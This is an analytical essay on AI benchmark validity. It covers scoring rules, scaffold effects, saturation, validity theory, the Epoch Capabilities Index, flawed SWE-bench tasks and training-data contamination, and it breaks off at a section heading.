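# Whether benchmark scores and automation rates measure progress in AI capability

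## What benchmark scores and automation rates are, and what makes them valid

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare artificial intelligence (AI) systems. Freiesleben and Zezulka (2026), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, trace the practice to DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense. DARPA had funded researchers who promised machine translation or object recognition within a few years and fell far short. In the late 1980s, it began to have researchers work on narrow problems with shared public data, and it judged their programs on examples it had kept out of that data. Companies now announce new models with a table of benchmark scores.

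An automation rate, a newer measure than a benchmark score, is the share of tasks or projects that an AI system completes to a stated human standard. Claims about how fast AI is advancing rest largely on benchmark scores and automation rates, and much of the argument over those claims is about what these numbers measure. Capability means what a system can do across a class of tasks, not just on the particular tasks in a test.

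### How answers become a score

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), a review of 445 benchmarks for language models, distinguishes the phenomenon a benchmark is meant to capture from its task and its metric. In the GSM8K benchmark, the phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is to answer grade-school word problems, and the metric is an exact match with the answer key. The phenomenon is the makers' interpretation of the task and metric, both of which anyone can inspect.

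Suppose an invented benchmark, "School Reasoning", has five word problems, and a system gets three attempts at each.

| Problem | Attempt 1 | Attempt 2 | Attempt 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | right | right | right |
| B | right | right | right |
| C | right | right | wrong |
| D | wrong | right | wrong |
| E | wrong | wrong | wrong |

Suppose a model attempts five problems three times each and gets nine of the fifteen answers right, a score of 60 per cent. If one success in three attempts is enough to count a problem as solved, the score is four out of five, or 80 per cent. If all three attempts must succeed, it is two out of five, or 40 per cent. Developers write "pass@k" for at least one success in k attempts and "pass^k" for k successes in k attempts. The gap between the two widens quickly as k increases. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* gives the example of a system that succeeds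 on 75 per cent of individual attempts but has only about a 42 per cent chance of succeeding three times in a row. Its chance of at least one success in three attempts is about 98 per cent.

Scores also depend on the scoring rule. Suppose the third answer to problem E was "0.75" and the key has "3/4". An exact-match rule marks that answer wrong. A rule that accepts equivalent answers raises the average to 67 per cent and the one-success score to 100. Anthropic describes a flight-booking test that its model Claude Opus 4.5 failed as written, although the model had found a loophole in the airline's policy that served the customer better than the expected solution.

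A human baseline is the score that people reach on the same tasks. If ten pupils average 70 per cent with one attempt each, the same answers from a system put it below human level if they are scored at 60 per cent and above it if they are scored at 80. For this reason *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological capability, requires developers to state how many people took the test, what qualifications they had, how they were recruited, and how their test differed from the AI's. According to Keller, Steed and Bergman in *Accelerating AI Innovation Through Measurement Science*, a post from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, many evaluations have no relevant baseline.

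An AI agent's score depends on both the model and its scaffold. An agent is an AI model that acts in several steps with tools such as a code editor or a browser, and the scaffold is the software that gives the model tools, memory and repeated attempts. In *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, Starace (2026) ran five models through three scaffolds on the same questions from GAIA, a benchmark of general-assistant tasks such as web research and reading files. On the harder of the two levels, Claude Opus 4.7's scores with the best and worst scaffolds differed by 28 percentage points, or by 14 if runs spoiled by a software defect count as failures. For GPT-5.5, the difference was 6 points. Some of the variation may be due to tools, since the simplest scaffold had a different set from the other two. The results went against Starace's prediction that stronger models would depend less on their scaffolds.

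A shift of that size would have little effect on comparisons if it changed all models' scores alike, but whether it does varies by benchmark. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) reports how similarly the same models rank under different scaffolds, with higher values for closer agreement. Agreement is 0.85 on CORE-Bench Hard, which tests whether agents can reproduce published research, and 0.15 on OnlineMind2Web, which sets tasks on live websites. The second estimate is very uncertain (anything from near 0 to 0.58 is plausible), but it is low enough that a ranking of models on OnlineMind2Web under a single scaffold deserves little trust.

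Benchmarks also stop being informative over time. A benchmark is saturated when the best systems score so high that it no longer separates them. The best programs now read the handwritten digits of MNIST, once a standard test in machine learning, with about 99.87 per cent accuracy. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) counts a benchmark as saturated when its top models are both statistically indistinguishable and close to the highest score that seems attainable. If the top models have similar scores well below that ceiling, the paper calls this stagnation. A benchmark on which systems have reached human level is not necessarily saturated, because several systems can beat the human baseline and still differ clearly from one another.

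Akhtar and colleagues measure saturation by dividing the gap between the best and fifth-best models' scores by the standard error of that gap to get R, then computing exp(−R²). The result is near 1 when the gap is much smaller than its standard error, and falls towards 0 as the gap grows beyond it. By this index, 29 of 60 benchmarks showed high or very high saturation, meaning 0.7 or above. That count depends on a modelling choice. To stop very large benchmarks from dominating, the formula uses the square root of the number of test items instead of the number itself. On a 400-item test where the best model scores 92 per cent and the fifth-best scores 90, the index is 0.95 with the square root and 0.38 with the true count. When Akhtar and colleagues switched to the true count across their data, only about 18 per cent of the benchmarks stayed in the same band of saturation, although the order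 from most to least saturated hardly changed.

### Three figures that pass as automation statistics

An automation rate is a test result. In the Remote Labor Index, a benchmark of real freelance projects, it is the share of projects on which human judges rate the AI's work at least as good as a paid professional's, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. An exposure estimate is a judgement about what share of an occupation's tasks AI could in principle speed up or perform. Records of use count the work that people actually give to AI systems. OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a November 2026 study with the freelance marketplace Upwork, compares what people use ChatGPT for with what they hire freelancers to do.

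None of these figures can be converted into another. An occupation can have high exposure, heavy use and a low automation rate if, for example, people use AI for first drafts but finish the work themselves.

### Validity

Psychologists faced this problem long before computer scientists did. An intelligence test counts correct answers to puzzles, but psychologists use the score to estimate a trait that nobody can observe directly. In psychological testing, validity is the degree to which evidence and theory support a given interpretation of a test score. As the psychologists Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl wrote in 1955, "One does not validate a test, but only a principle for making inferences." The same test can therefore be valid for one purpose and useless for another.

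*Measurement to Meaning* (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) applies the idea to AI with an example from the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for secondary-school students. A system answers 15 of 20 olympiad problems correctly, and someone takes this score of 75 per cent as evidence that the system can reason.

Content validity is the degree to which a benchmark's tasks cover the ability it is meant to measure. Olympiad problems cover competition mathematics well because they draw on algebra, geometry, number theory and combinatorics. But they leave out much of reasoning in general, such as common sense and judgement from incomplete evidence.

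Criterion validity is the degree to which a score agrees with or predicts an outcome that matters outside the test. For example, one could check whether systems with higher olympiad scores also make fewer errors in an engineering firm's calculations. Predictive validity is the part of criterion validity that concerns how well a score predicts later outcomes, such as next month's errors.

Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the construct it is meant to measure. A construct is an abstract quality, such as reasoning, that nobody can measure directly. A test can lack construct validity because it captures too little of the construct or because its scores depend on something else. An example of the second problem is contamination, the presence of test items or close copies of them in a system's training data, which may let the system score well by recall. Evidence that a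 reasoning test has construct validity includes scores that correlate with those on other reasoning tests but not with those on tests of unrelated things such as memorisation.

Bean and colleagues use construct validity as the umbrella term for all these kinds of validity. Salaudeen and colleagues keep them separate, which seems more useful for AI. If olympiad scores reliably predict accuracy on college linear algebra, a user can rely on them for that purpose even while experts argue over whether "mathematical reasoning" is the right name for what they measure.

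### The ladder of claims

The olympiad score of 75 per cent might appear in support of any of four claims, each further from the data than the one before:

1. Performance on these tasks: the system solves problems like these about three times in four.
2. Capability in the domain: the system is good at mathematics.
3. General intelligence or understanding: the system reasons, and grasps what it is doing.
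4. Effects in the world: the system will speed up research, or replace some of the people who do it.

Even the claim about performance on these tasks goes beyond the raw count. *New Report*, from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, separates accuracy on a benchmark's own questions from accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. The system averaged 60 per cent on the five invented problems above, but the standard error for the wider population of such problems is about 19 points, so the true figure could be almost anywhere between 20 and 100 per cent. Real benchmarks have more questions, but often too few to show which of two systems with similar scores is better. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions, Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* reports that one model's average ranged from 74 to 80 per cent under different prompts and settings,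 and that differences of this size were within the noise.

Size is one of three conditions Freiesleben and Zezulka give for this kind of inference. The test data must also be independent of the model, which contamination violates, and the items must be random draws from the population the claim is about.

A claim about a whole domain needs results from other tests in that domain and an argument that the tests represent it. The best-studied case is ImageNet, a benchmark of labelled photographs that guided computer vision research for years. When researchers rebuilt its test set using the original method, models scored about 11 to 14 per cent worse, but their ranking stayed the same. Freiesleben and Zezulka conclude that ImageNet supports claims about which model is better at classifying images, but gives much weaker support to claims about how often a model will be right on new kinds of images.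 Another weakness is that each photograph has only one label, although roughly a fifth of them could reasonably have several.

More data of the same sort do not strengthen a claim that a model has general intelligence or understanding. A thousand more olympiad problems would only make the estimate of its performance on olympiad problems more precise. According to Freiesleben and Zezulka, the claim needs a theory that explains what the construct is and how it relates to other constructs, along with test items that the theory links to the construct. Psychologists have worked on such theories of human cognition for decades and still disagree, and it is unclear whether these theories apply to language models at all.

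Claims about effects in the world require measuring what happens to output, errors, costs or employment once people use the system. Keller and colleagues list as an open question how well tests before release predict what happens afterwards. Claims about effects do not depend on the claim about intelligence. A system might transform bookkeeping without understanding accounts, and a very capable system might change little if checking its work takes as long as doing it. The ladder therefore orders claims by their distance from the test data, and evidence can support the claims at the top without supporting every claim below them.

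There are four main positions on these claims. The first is that benchmark scores taken together track a real capability that extends well beyond the test items. The second is that many benchmarks do not measure the abilities they are named for. The third is that the scores are accurate but correct answers do not show intelligence. The fourth is that understanding requires embodiment, a body that senses and acts in the physical world.

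## The case that scores track real capability

Two arguments support the view that scores track real capability. One is that we should judge the intelligence of machines the way we judge each other's. The other is that models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on most others, including benchmarks that test quite different things.

### Judging machines as people judge one another

In a *Nature* comment, *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) argue from behaviour that large language models (LLMs), the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, already have general intelligence by reasonable standards. The four authors work in philosophy, linguistics and machine learning at the University of California San Diego.

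The authors argue that we should judge artificial systems by the rule we use for people, according to extracts in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, a post on the philosophy news site Daily Nous. People conclude that a colleague understands thermodynamics by talking to her and watching her solve problems, without looking inside her head. No single test settles the matter, but evidence accumulates. The authors assume that humans have general intelligence and set aside the view that nothing does.

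They start from a common informal definition of general intelligence as the ability to do almost all the cognitive tasks that a human can do. They do not think this definition gives a sharp threshold, so they reason from clear cases. A person has general intelligence, but a pocket calculator does not, because it can do only arithmetic, even though it does that better than anyone. They therefore look for both breadth and depth. Johnson, in an account for their university, explains breadth as ability across domains such as mathematics, language, science, practical reasoning and creative work, and depth as strong performance within each.

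Much of the argument is about what general intelligence does not require. It does not require perfection, since experts make mistakes in their own fields, or mastery of everything, which no individual has. A system also need not work the way a brain does or surpass people. The authors also reject tests of speed, efficiency and profitability, which they think the industry has slipped into the discussion. They reject most of these requirements on the principle that a standard ordinary people fail cannot be a condition of the intelligence ordinary people have.

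Chen and colleagues sort the evidence into three tiers of difficulty. The lowest is the level of the Turing test, in which a judge chats by text and guesses whether the other party is human. It requires basic literacy and adequate conversation. The expert tier requires gold-medal performance at olympiads, PhD-level problem solving in several fields, and competent creative and practical reasoning. The top tier requires revolutionary scientific discoveries. In February 2026, Chen and colleagues judged that the best LLMs had met the first two tiers. They did not think general intelligence required the third, since very few humans ever reach it. The results they cite include a March 2025 Turing test in which judges took GPT-4.5 for the human 73 per cent of the time, more often than they picked the actual humans. LLMs had also worked with leading mathematicians to prove theorems and had produced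 scientific hypotheses that later experiments supported.

Critics reply that a system can perform this well and still lack some underlying ability, and Chen and colleagues address each candidate for what is missing. One is a world model, an internal representation of how the physical environment works. Chen and colleagues answer that a system has one if it can correctly work out what would happen under different conditions. By that standard, a system that can say how a bridge would behave under twice its usual load has some model of bridges. This answer replaces a question about the system's internals with one about its behaviour, so it will mostly persuade readers who already accepted the behavioural rule.

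They concede that LLMs do not form independent goals and that even coding agents typically start work only when a user gives them a task. But they argue that the Oracle at Delphi, understood as a system that answers accurately when someone consults it, would count as intelligent without ever starting anything on its own. Will Conner, a commenter at Daily Nous, objects that a general intelligence might have to form new goals when a situation changes and then pursue them adaptively, and that the oracle example assumes it need not. Conner has a point about what general intelligence requires, but it matters less for reading benchmark scores, because a benchmark supplies the system's goal.

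They answer the objection about bodies in a similar way. People would call an alien intelligent if it communicated only by radio, and Stephen Hawking dealt with the world almost entirely through text and synthesised speech, so they consider it anthropocentric to ask more of AI. Daniel Story, another commenter, points out that they defined general intelligence by the tasks humans can do, and some of those tasks involve controlling a body. Limiting the definition to tasks a person could do through a screen and keyboard would solve this problem, but the resulting claim would be narrower than the headline, though still a large one.

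The "stochastic parrot" objection holds that LLMs merely recombine patterns from their training data and so must fail on truly new problems. Unlike the other objections, it makes a testable prediction, and a new theorem or confirmed hypothesis from an LLM counts against it. A defender can always reply that those problems were not new enough, but Chen and colleagues regard hypotheses that "retreat before each new success" as dogma. In *Do LLMs already have human-level intelligence?*, a discussion on the philosophy blog Leiter Reports, one contributor held that LLMs only interpolate, that is, fill in between examples they have seen, but added that most human work, including science, is interpolation too. Another doubted that the distinction between interpolation and extrapolation still means much, because training data have so many dimensions that almost any new input falls outside the region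 the examples cover, and nobody can say exactly what an LLM's training data contain.

The most damaging objection is to the behavioural rule itself. The philosopher Tim Maudlin, who commented on both sites, points out that a large enough look-up table could handle any exchange by keyboard, and nobody would call the table intelligent. Maudlin argues that the step from behaviour to intelligence is an inference to the best explanation, which should use everything the judge knows. The judge knows that a person's answers come from an ordinary human brain, while an LLM's come from a system that engineers built to produce text like a human's. A judge assessing an LLM is therefore like a shopper who has learned that somebody is stocking the shelves with imitation fruit. Walter Quattrociocchi, Valerio Capraro and Gary Marcus also dispute, in a response to the comment, that correct answers show intelligence.

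Maudlin's objection weakens the case for calling a system intelligent more than the case for calling it capable. A table that answered every question correctly would be extremely capable, whether or not it was intelligent. So someone could reject Chen and colleagues' conclusion and still accept that wide success on hard tests is good evidence of what a system can do.

### The common factor

In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman observed that people who did well on one mental test tended to do well on others, even when the tests had little in common. He proposed a single underlying factor, general intelligence or *g*, to explain this. AI models show a similar pattern in their benchmark scores.

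The research group Epoch AI compared how pairs of benchmarks rank the models scored on both. The median rank correlation was 0.73, where 1 means that two benchmarks put the models in the same order and 0 means that the orders are unrelated. The median was only slightly lower for pairs from different categories (0.68) than for pairs within a category such as mathematics or coding (0.79).

Principal component analysis is another way to look for a common factor. It finds the weighted sum of benchmark scores that accounts for as much of the variation between models as possible, then a second sum, uncorrelated with the first, that accounts for as much of the remainder as possible. In Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, the first component accounts for about half the variance. The paper's main benchmarks, which range from graduate science questions to programming to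 computer-aided design, all have positive weights of similar size in this component. If the benchmarks measured unrelated skills, no single sum would account for nearly as much of the variance. However, most models have not taken most benchmarks, and the analysis fills the gaps with values from similar models, which probably makes the data look more consistent than they are.

### How the Epoch Capabilities Index works

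The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) is a capability index, one number for a system's general level, which a statistical model estimates from its scores on many benchmarks. It borrows its method from item response theory, which educational testers developed to compare students who had sat different exams. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the formula:

expected score = 1 / (1 + exp(−α(C − D)))

C is the model's capability and D is the benchmark's difficulty, both on the same scale. When they are equal, the expected score is 50 per cent. The score follows an S-shaped (logistic) curve, approaching 100 per cent as C rises above D and zero as C falls below it. The slope, α, sets how quickly the score changes with C. The benchmarks WeirdML and ARC-AGI both have a difficulty of about 145, but their slopes are 0.08 and 0.21. To go from 20 to 80 per cent, a model therefore needs about 35 more points of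 capability on WeirdML but only about 13 on ARC-AGI.

Take two invented models, A with a capability of 130 and B with 150, and three invented benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Difficulty | Slope | Model A's expected score | Model B's expected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old | 110 | 0.15 | 95% | over 99% |
| Middle | 140 | 0.10 | 27% | 73% |
| New | 170 | 0.10 | 2% | 12% |

For Model A on Middle, capability minus difficulty is −10. Multiplying by the slope gives −1, which the formula converts to 27 per cent. The same 20-point difference in capability between the models produces a gap of 46 percentage points on Middle, 10 on New and about 5 on Old, where a few faulty questions could hide it.

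In practice researchers start with the scores and work backwards. Suppose they know the three slopes but none of the capabilities or difficulties. They tested Model A, the first released, on Old and Middle. Old was saturated by the time Model B appeared, so they tested B only on Middle and New. They can compare the two models through Middle, where A scored 27 per cent and B scored 73. Those scores correspond to −1 and +1 inside the formula, a difference of 2, and dividing by the slope of 0.10 puts B 20 points above A. B's 12 per cent on New corresponds to −2, so New's difficulty is 20 points above B's capability. If a third model is tested only on New and scores 50 per cent, its capability must equal New's difficulty. That puts it 40 points above Model A, although the two have no test in common.

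This is how the index can keep measuring progress after individual benchmarks stop being useful. With real data, the fit estimates all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) introduced the method, using 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible combinations. The current version also gives each model a range of plausible values. It includes a model only if at least four of its scores fall between 10 and 90 per cent, since scores near either end provide little information about the model's capability. The fit doesn't use release dates or computing power, so any steady rise over time comes from the scores.

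Epoch AI fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) at 130 and GPT-5 (August 2025) at 150. Epoch AI's page *GPT-5.2* listed 173 as the best score among 242 models in late November 2026. If GPT-5 would score 50 per cent on a benchmark with a slope of 0.10, a model at 173 would score about 91 per cent.

Scores have risen faster with models that reason step by step before answering, which began to appear in September 2024. Epoch AI fitted one line to the record-setting models of this kind and another to those of the earlier kind. Using data from 1 September 2026, it found growth of 14 points a year for reasoning models and 6 for the others. The score of 173 is slightly above the reasoning line's value of about 169 for early December, but within its 90 per cent range. Small differences mean little, because scores change whenever the index is refitted with new data. GPT-5.2, for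 example, stood at 153 in the September data and at 155 in November. Epoch AI also warned in an April report that the speed-up may not extend to tasks whose answers are harder to verify.

Ho and colleagues report that, for benchmarks with more than 40 scores, their single capability index accounts for about 81 per cent of the variation on average, though they had fitted the index to those same scores. They also ran a harder check against time horizons. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured in human working time, that it completes with a given probability. They fitted a line from capability to the logarithm of the time horizon on about 60 per cent of the models and kept the rest for validation. The index accounted for 85 per cent of the variation, against a median of 62 per cent for single benchmarks with enough data to compare. This is real but limited evidence of criterion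 validity, because the time horizons also come from test tasks, though a different set. It shows that the index can predict results on some other tests, but not how well it predicts performance in a workplace.

### What else could produce a common factor

Correlated scores do not have to come from a single ability. If a company releases one model a year for six years, and each year buys more training data for both chess and French, the two skills will rank the six models identically even if they are unrelated. Their rank correlation will be 1. Epoch AI says its own figures show inflated correlations for benchmarks that span many years, because models released far apart in time will rank similarly on almost any benchmark. Size has the same effect, since a larger model is usually better at most things, and researchers have proposed a "structured capabilities model" to separate a model's abilities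 from its scale.

Capability gained through larger models and more spending is still real. A company that trains a bigger model that is better at both chess and French has made a more capable system. But attributing the gains to size and spending changes the prediction for a third skill that nobody trained the model for.

Epoch AI describes two possible worlds. In the "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated, so a developer who raises it improves the model at everything. In the "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, and developers work on each one because customers want them all. Benchmark scores would look much the same in both worlds. A law firm that wants a model for a kind of document no benchmark covers should be more hopeful in the deep world, because in the contingent one someone must first pay for the training.

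AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go program, played Go at a superhuman level but could do nothing else. Early LLMs, by contrast, learned to predict ordinary web text and then beat specialised programs at one language task after another.

The best clue in the scores themselves is the second principal component, which the post calls "Claudiness". Models high on it do well at tasks that involve acting through software and badly at vision and advanced mathematics, and the five highest were all versions of Anthropic's Claude. This suggests that Anthropic chose to work on coding agents and that this work did not automatically make its models good at vision and advanced mathematics. The component is only borderline significant, and the post treats it as weak evidence for the contingent world. It finds stronger evidence in how much developers spend on specialised training data for particular industries,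 though that spending would also make sense if the training generalised well.

Ho and colleagues found the same kind of specialisation where their index mispredicted scores. On SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored higher than its general level predicted. On GeoBench, which involves images, several Claude models scored lower than predicted and Google's Gemini models scored higher.

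Researchers also disagree about whether there is only one factor. Burnell and colleagues found three in 2023, for reasoning, comprehension and language modelling, while Ilić found one in the same year. The *ADELE technical blog*, which accompanies a method for rating the abilities that test questions demand, attributes such conflicts partly to the choice of tests. Psychologists spent decades putting together sets of tests that cover most of human intelligence, and nobody has done the equivalent for AI. An index built from benchmarks also depends on which ones are chosen. Ho and colleagues say that their benchmarks probably lean towards mathematics and reasoning, and that splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would roughly double its weight in the result.

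A direct test would be to see whether scores on an unusual benchmark that no developer had prepared for still followed the general factor. But outsiders do not know what the models saw in training, so they cannot tell which tasks are unusual. Until they can, the general factor is good evidence of broad capability across the kinds of task that developers work on, but much weaker evidence of capability on tasks developers have ignored.

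### A scale without a zero or a unit

The index is also limited because its zero and the size of a point are conventions. The formula depends only on the difference between capability and difficulty, so adding 1,000 to every capability and every difficulty would leave all the predicted scores unchanged. So would doubling every capability and difficulty and halving every slope. GPT-5 scored about 2.65 in the original paper and scores 150 now, although the model did not change. It is therefore meaningless to say that a model at 150 is 15 per cent more capable than one at 130.

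Differences between scores are more reliable, though less so than they look. Epoch AI intends the scale to be linear, so that a gain from 100 to 110 is in theory as impressive as one from 140 to 150. But which gains count as equal depends on the logistic curve, which treats a rise from 50 to 73 per cent on any one benchmark as the same gain in capability as a rise from 73 to 88. Another S-shaped curve might fit the scores about as well and keep the models in much the same order, but space them differently. The comparison between 14 points a year and 6 depends partly on that spacing. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, goes further and argues that AI capability has no good vertical axis, because every available measure tracks something related to capability and may stretch or compress differences in it.

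When Epoch AI launched the index, a gain of 5 points corresponded to roughly a doubling of the time horizon. The same models therefore form a straight line on a chart of the index and an exponential curve on a chart of time horizons, and neither chart can show which shape capability itself follows.

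## The objection that benchmarks do not measure what they name

Anyone who combines benchmarks into an index has to assume that the separate scores are meaningful. Critics of benchmark measurement doubt this. They argue that a test labelled "reasoning" or "software engineering" may measure something narrower, or something else, so that a high score supports a more limited claim than the label suggests. Their objection does not depend on whether machines can be intelligent.

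### Why no finite test is general

Raji, Bender and colleagues made an influential early version of the objection in *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (2021). The title refers to a children's book in which the Muppet Grover visits a museum that claims to hold everything in the world. He walks through oddly chosen rooms, such as one for carrots, until he reaches a door marked "Everything Else" that leads outside.

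Raji and colleagues thought two leading benchmarks of the time invited the same mistake. One of ImageNet's creators had described it as an attempt to map the entire world of objects. GLUE's creators presented it, a collection of English-language tasks, as a test of general language understanding. Neither collection was based on a theory of what it should cover. ImageNet took its categories from twelve branches of WordNet, a database of English words built by researchers in another field for another purpose. GLUE's creators informally asked colleagues for ideas, received 30 proposals, and chose among them partly by licensing, file format and whether existing systems still had room to improve. The chosen tasks barely covered negation or how context changes a sentence's meaning.

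A poll of a thousand voters can represent a country because the pollster knows who the voters are and can draw from them at random. A defender could argue that a benchmark samples language understanding in the same way, but nobody has a list of everything that counts as understanding language, so there is nothing to draw from. A bigger test would not solve this.

The argument limits what a score means but does not make the score worthless. Raji and colleagues accept that benchmarks are useful for concrete tasks of known scope, and they were criticizing the use of a single dataset to represent a general ability. Their argument is weaker against the common factor in dozens of different benchmarks, although it still applies to whatever all of those benchmarks leave out.

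Criticism of this kind has grown quickly. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?*, by Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues, covers about 110 publications from 2014 to 2024 that are mainly about the shortcomings of benchmarks. More than half of them appeared in 2023 or later.

### What a review of 445 benchmarks found

The review by Bean and colleagues shows how common some of these shortcomings are. They started with 46,114 papers from six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing. A keyword search reduced these to 2,189, screening with an OpenAI model left 522, and human reviewers kept the 445 that introduced a new benchmark for language models or substantially changed an old one. Twenty-nine experts then answered 21 questions about the papers, covering what each paper claimed its benchmark measured, where the tasks came from, how answers were scored, and what evidence the paper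 gave for its interpretation.

| Feature of the benchmark paper | Share of the 445 |
|---|---|
| No definition of what the benchmark measures | 22% |
| A definition, but a contested one | 37% |
| Tasks drawn entirely from convenience samples | 12% |
| Tasks drawn partly from convenience samples | 27% |
| No uncertainty estimates or statistical tests when comparing models | 84% |
| No evidence offered for construct validity | 47% |

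The Oxford Internet Institute's press release for the review, *Study identifies weaknesses in how AI systems are evaluated* (2025), described the first problem more simply, reporting that around half the benchmarks aimed to measure abstract ideas without clearly defining them. This description doesn't separate disputed definitions from missing ones. If a paper defines "harmlessness" precisely, readers know what the score refers to even if other researchers reject the definition, which they can't know if the paper doesn't define the term.

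A convenience sample is whatever data a benchmark's creators had available. One example is the AIME, a mathematics contest that many developers use as a benchmark. Contestants may not use calculators, so the problem writers choose numbers that keep the arithmetic easy. A model's score on the AIME is therefore weak evidence of how well it would handle the same mathematics with larger numbers.

The percentages are less reliable than they look. Two reviewers independently read 46 of the papers, and their agreement averaged 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The review also leaves out benchmarks that companies release without peer review, and it mostly records what authors reported, so a benchmark might be valid even if its authors gave no evidence of validity. Bean and colleagues consider GSM8K a generally valid test of grade-school mathematics, despite signs of contamination,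 but they are more doubtful about describing it as a test of logical reasoning.

### How a score goes wrong

SWE-bench Verified, for a time the standard test of AI programming, shows several ways a score can mislead. Each of its 500 problems comes from a real issue in one of 12 open-source Python projects. The model receives a description of the issue and the code from before a programmer fixed it, and must write a fix that passes tests it cannot see. These tests are used to grade every model's fix, but programmers originally wrote them to check one particular fix.

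OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 problems that the company's o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious faults in 59.4 per cent. Many tests required details of the original fix that nobody could have known from the description. One required a function called "get_annotation", which the description never mentioned, so a correct solution that used a different name would fail. Other tests checked for additional features the description had not requested.

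The figure of 59.4 per cent applies only to the audited problems, which OpenAI had picked because models often failed them. It amounts to about 82 problems, or 16 per cent of the whole benchmark. If all the other problems were sound, a system that solved every sound problem and no faulty one would score about 84 per cent. The best published score at the time was 80.9 per cent. The apparent slowdown in AI programming may therefore have been largely because systems had few solvable problems left on the benchmark.

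An answer key can also be too lenient, so that a system passes without doing what the task asks. OpenAI had recommended SWE-Bench Pro, a newer benchmark with longer tasks, as a replacement. A day later, *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reported on 100 randomly chosen problems that its author had checked with help from Anthropic's Claude. The most common fault was tests that barely checked the requested feature. One task was to let people register with an invitation and no email address, but both of its tests supplied an email address, so a model could pass without adding that feature. In another task, the original programmers had accidentally made "is not one of" behave like "is one of", and the tests required the same mistake.

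OpenAI then audited the 731 public tasks itself. Its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimated that about 30 per cent were broken and withdrew the company's recommendation. *SWE-Bench Pro Is Broken. So Is Your Procurement Logic* (2026), by the software vendor Hyrax, dates the withdrawal to 8 July, less than five months after the recommendation.

The audit's human reviewers judged 34.1 per cent of the tasks broken, including 9.4 per cent whose main fault was lenient tests. A model that passed every sound task and every lenient one would score about 75 per cent, but the best models scored 80.3. Either the reviewers were too harsh, or the models passed tasks that a competent programmer with only the description should have failed. The models might have inferred the missing requirements from the surrounding code, or remembered them from training.

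Even a sound set of tests checks only part of what programmers care about. METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) reports that maintainers would reject many of the code changes that pass the tests.

#### Contamination

The most familiar reason for a benchmark score to come out too high is that the model has memorized the answers. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) lists several ways test items get into training data. When developers collect text from the web, they may pick up a copy of the benchmark, or blog posts and teaching materials that discuss its problems. The question-and-answer sets that developers use for later training can also contain test items, and some developers include them on purpose.

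OpenAI suspected contamination when GPT-5.2 solved 31 SWE-bench Verified problems that its reviewers considered almost impossible. One problem's hidden tests required a parameter called "edit_only" that the description did not explicitly ask for. GPT-5.2 wrote in its reasoning that the project might have added such a parameter around version 4.1. OpenAI then used GPT-5 to question models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google about the benchmark, and all three could reproduce the original fix or the exact wording of the problem for some tasks. OpenAI published examples rather than a count, so the results show that models from all three companies were contaminated, but not how much this raised their scores.

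Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) estimated the effect of contamination in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, using Olmo 3, a model whose developers publish its training data. They searched a 1 per cent sample of the text from its initial training and all the data from its later training. They looked for verbatim copies of test problems and for "semantic duplicates", differently worded items from which a model can learn how to solve a test problem. They found at least one semantic duplicate for every problem in MBPP, a set of basic Python exercises, and for 76 per cent of the problems they checked from CodeForces, a programming contest site. The usual filters look for matching strings of text, and no single filter removed more than 6.5 per cent of these duplicates.

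The search also found verbatim copies of at least 49.5 per cent of ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles, in data from Olmo 3's later training. Olmo's developers had reported results on ZebraLogic and have since corrected the error. They made this mistake even though they publish and filter their data, so outsiders have little reason to assume that companies with secret data avoid it.

#### Training aimed at the test

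Spiesberger and colleagues next measured how the duplicates affect scores. They split MuSR, a benchmark of reasoning about short stories, into halves and trained Olmo 3 on copies or rewordings of one half. Accuracy rose by about 20 percentage points on both that half and the half the model had not seen. Performance on a related benchmark of detective puzzles did not improve. Training on texts that merely resembled MuSR problems had almost no effect.

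This is roughly what happens when a school drills its pupils on past papers. They get better at the exam, including questions they have never seen, without getting much better at the subject. So a developer cannot rule out the problem by showing that a model does equally well on test items absent from its training data.

Scores on unseen MuSR problems also rose when rewordings made up a smaller share of the training items, 4 in every 10,000, which is the rate that Spiesberger and colleagues estimate for real training data. The gain was 10 to 11 points in Olmo 3 and two versions of Qwen, a Chinese model. However, their search of Olmo 3's data had found no duplicates of MuSR, so the experiment shows what that rate of contamination could do to a benchmark, not that Olmo 3's published MuSR score is 10 points too high. The detective puzzles are also a weak comparison. Olmo 3 scored 28 per cent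 on them when guessing would give about 24, and a model that can hardly do a test may fail to improve on it for many reasons.

Developers can train to the test without intending to. Researchers try many techniques and keep those that raise scores on widely watched benchmarks, so over time the surviving techniques suit those benchmarks in particular. Some companies have also cheated on purpose. Raji and colleagues recall that the Chinese company Baidu did so on ImageNet to support its marketing.

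#### Narrow content and wrong labels

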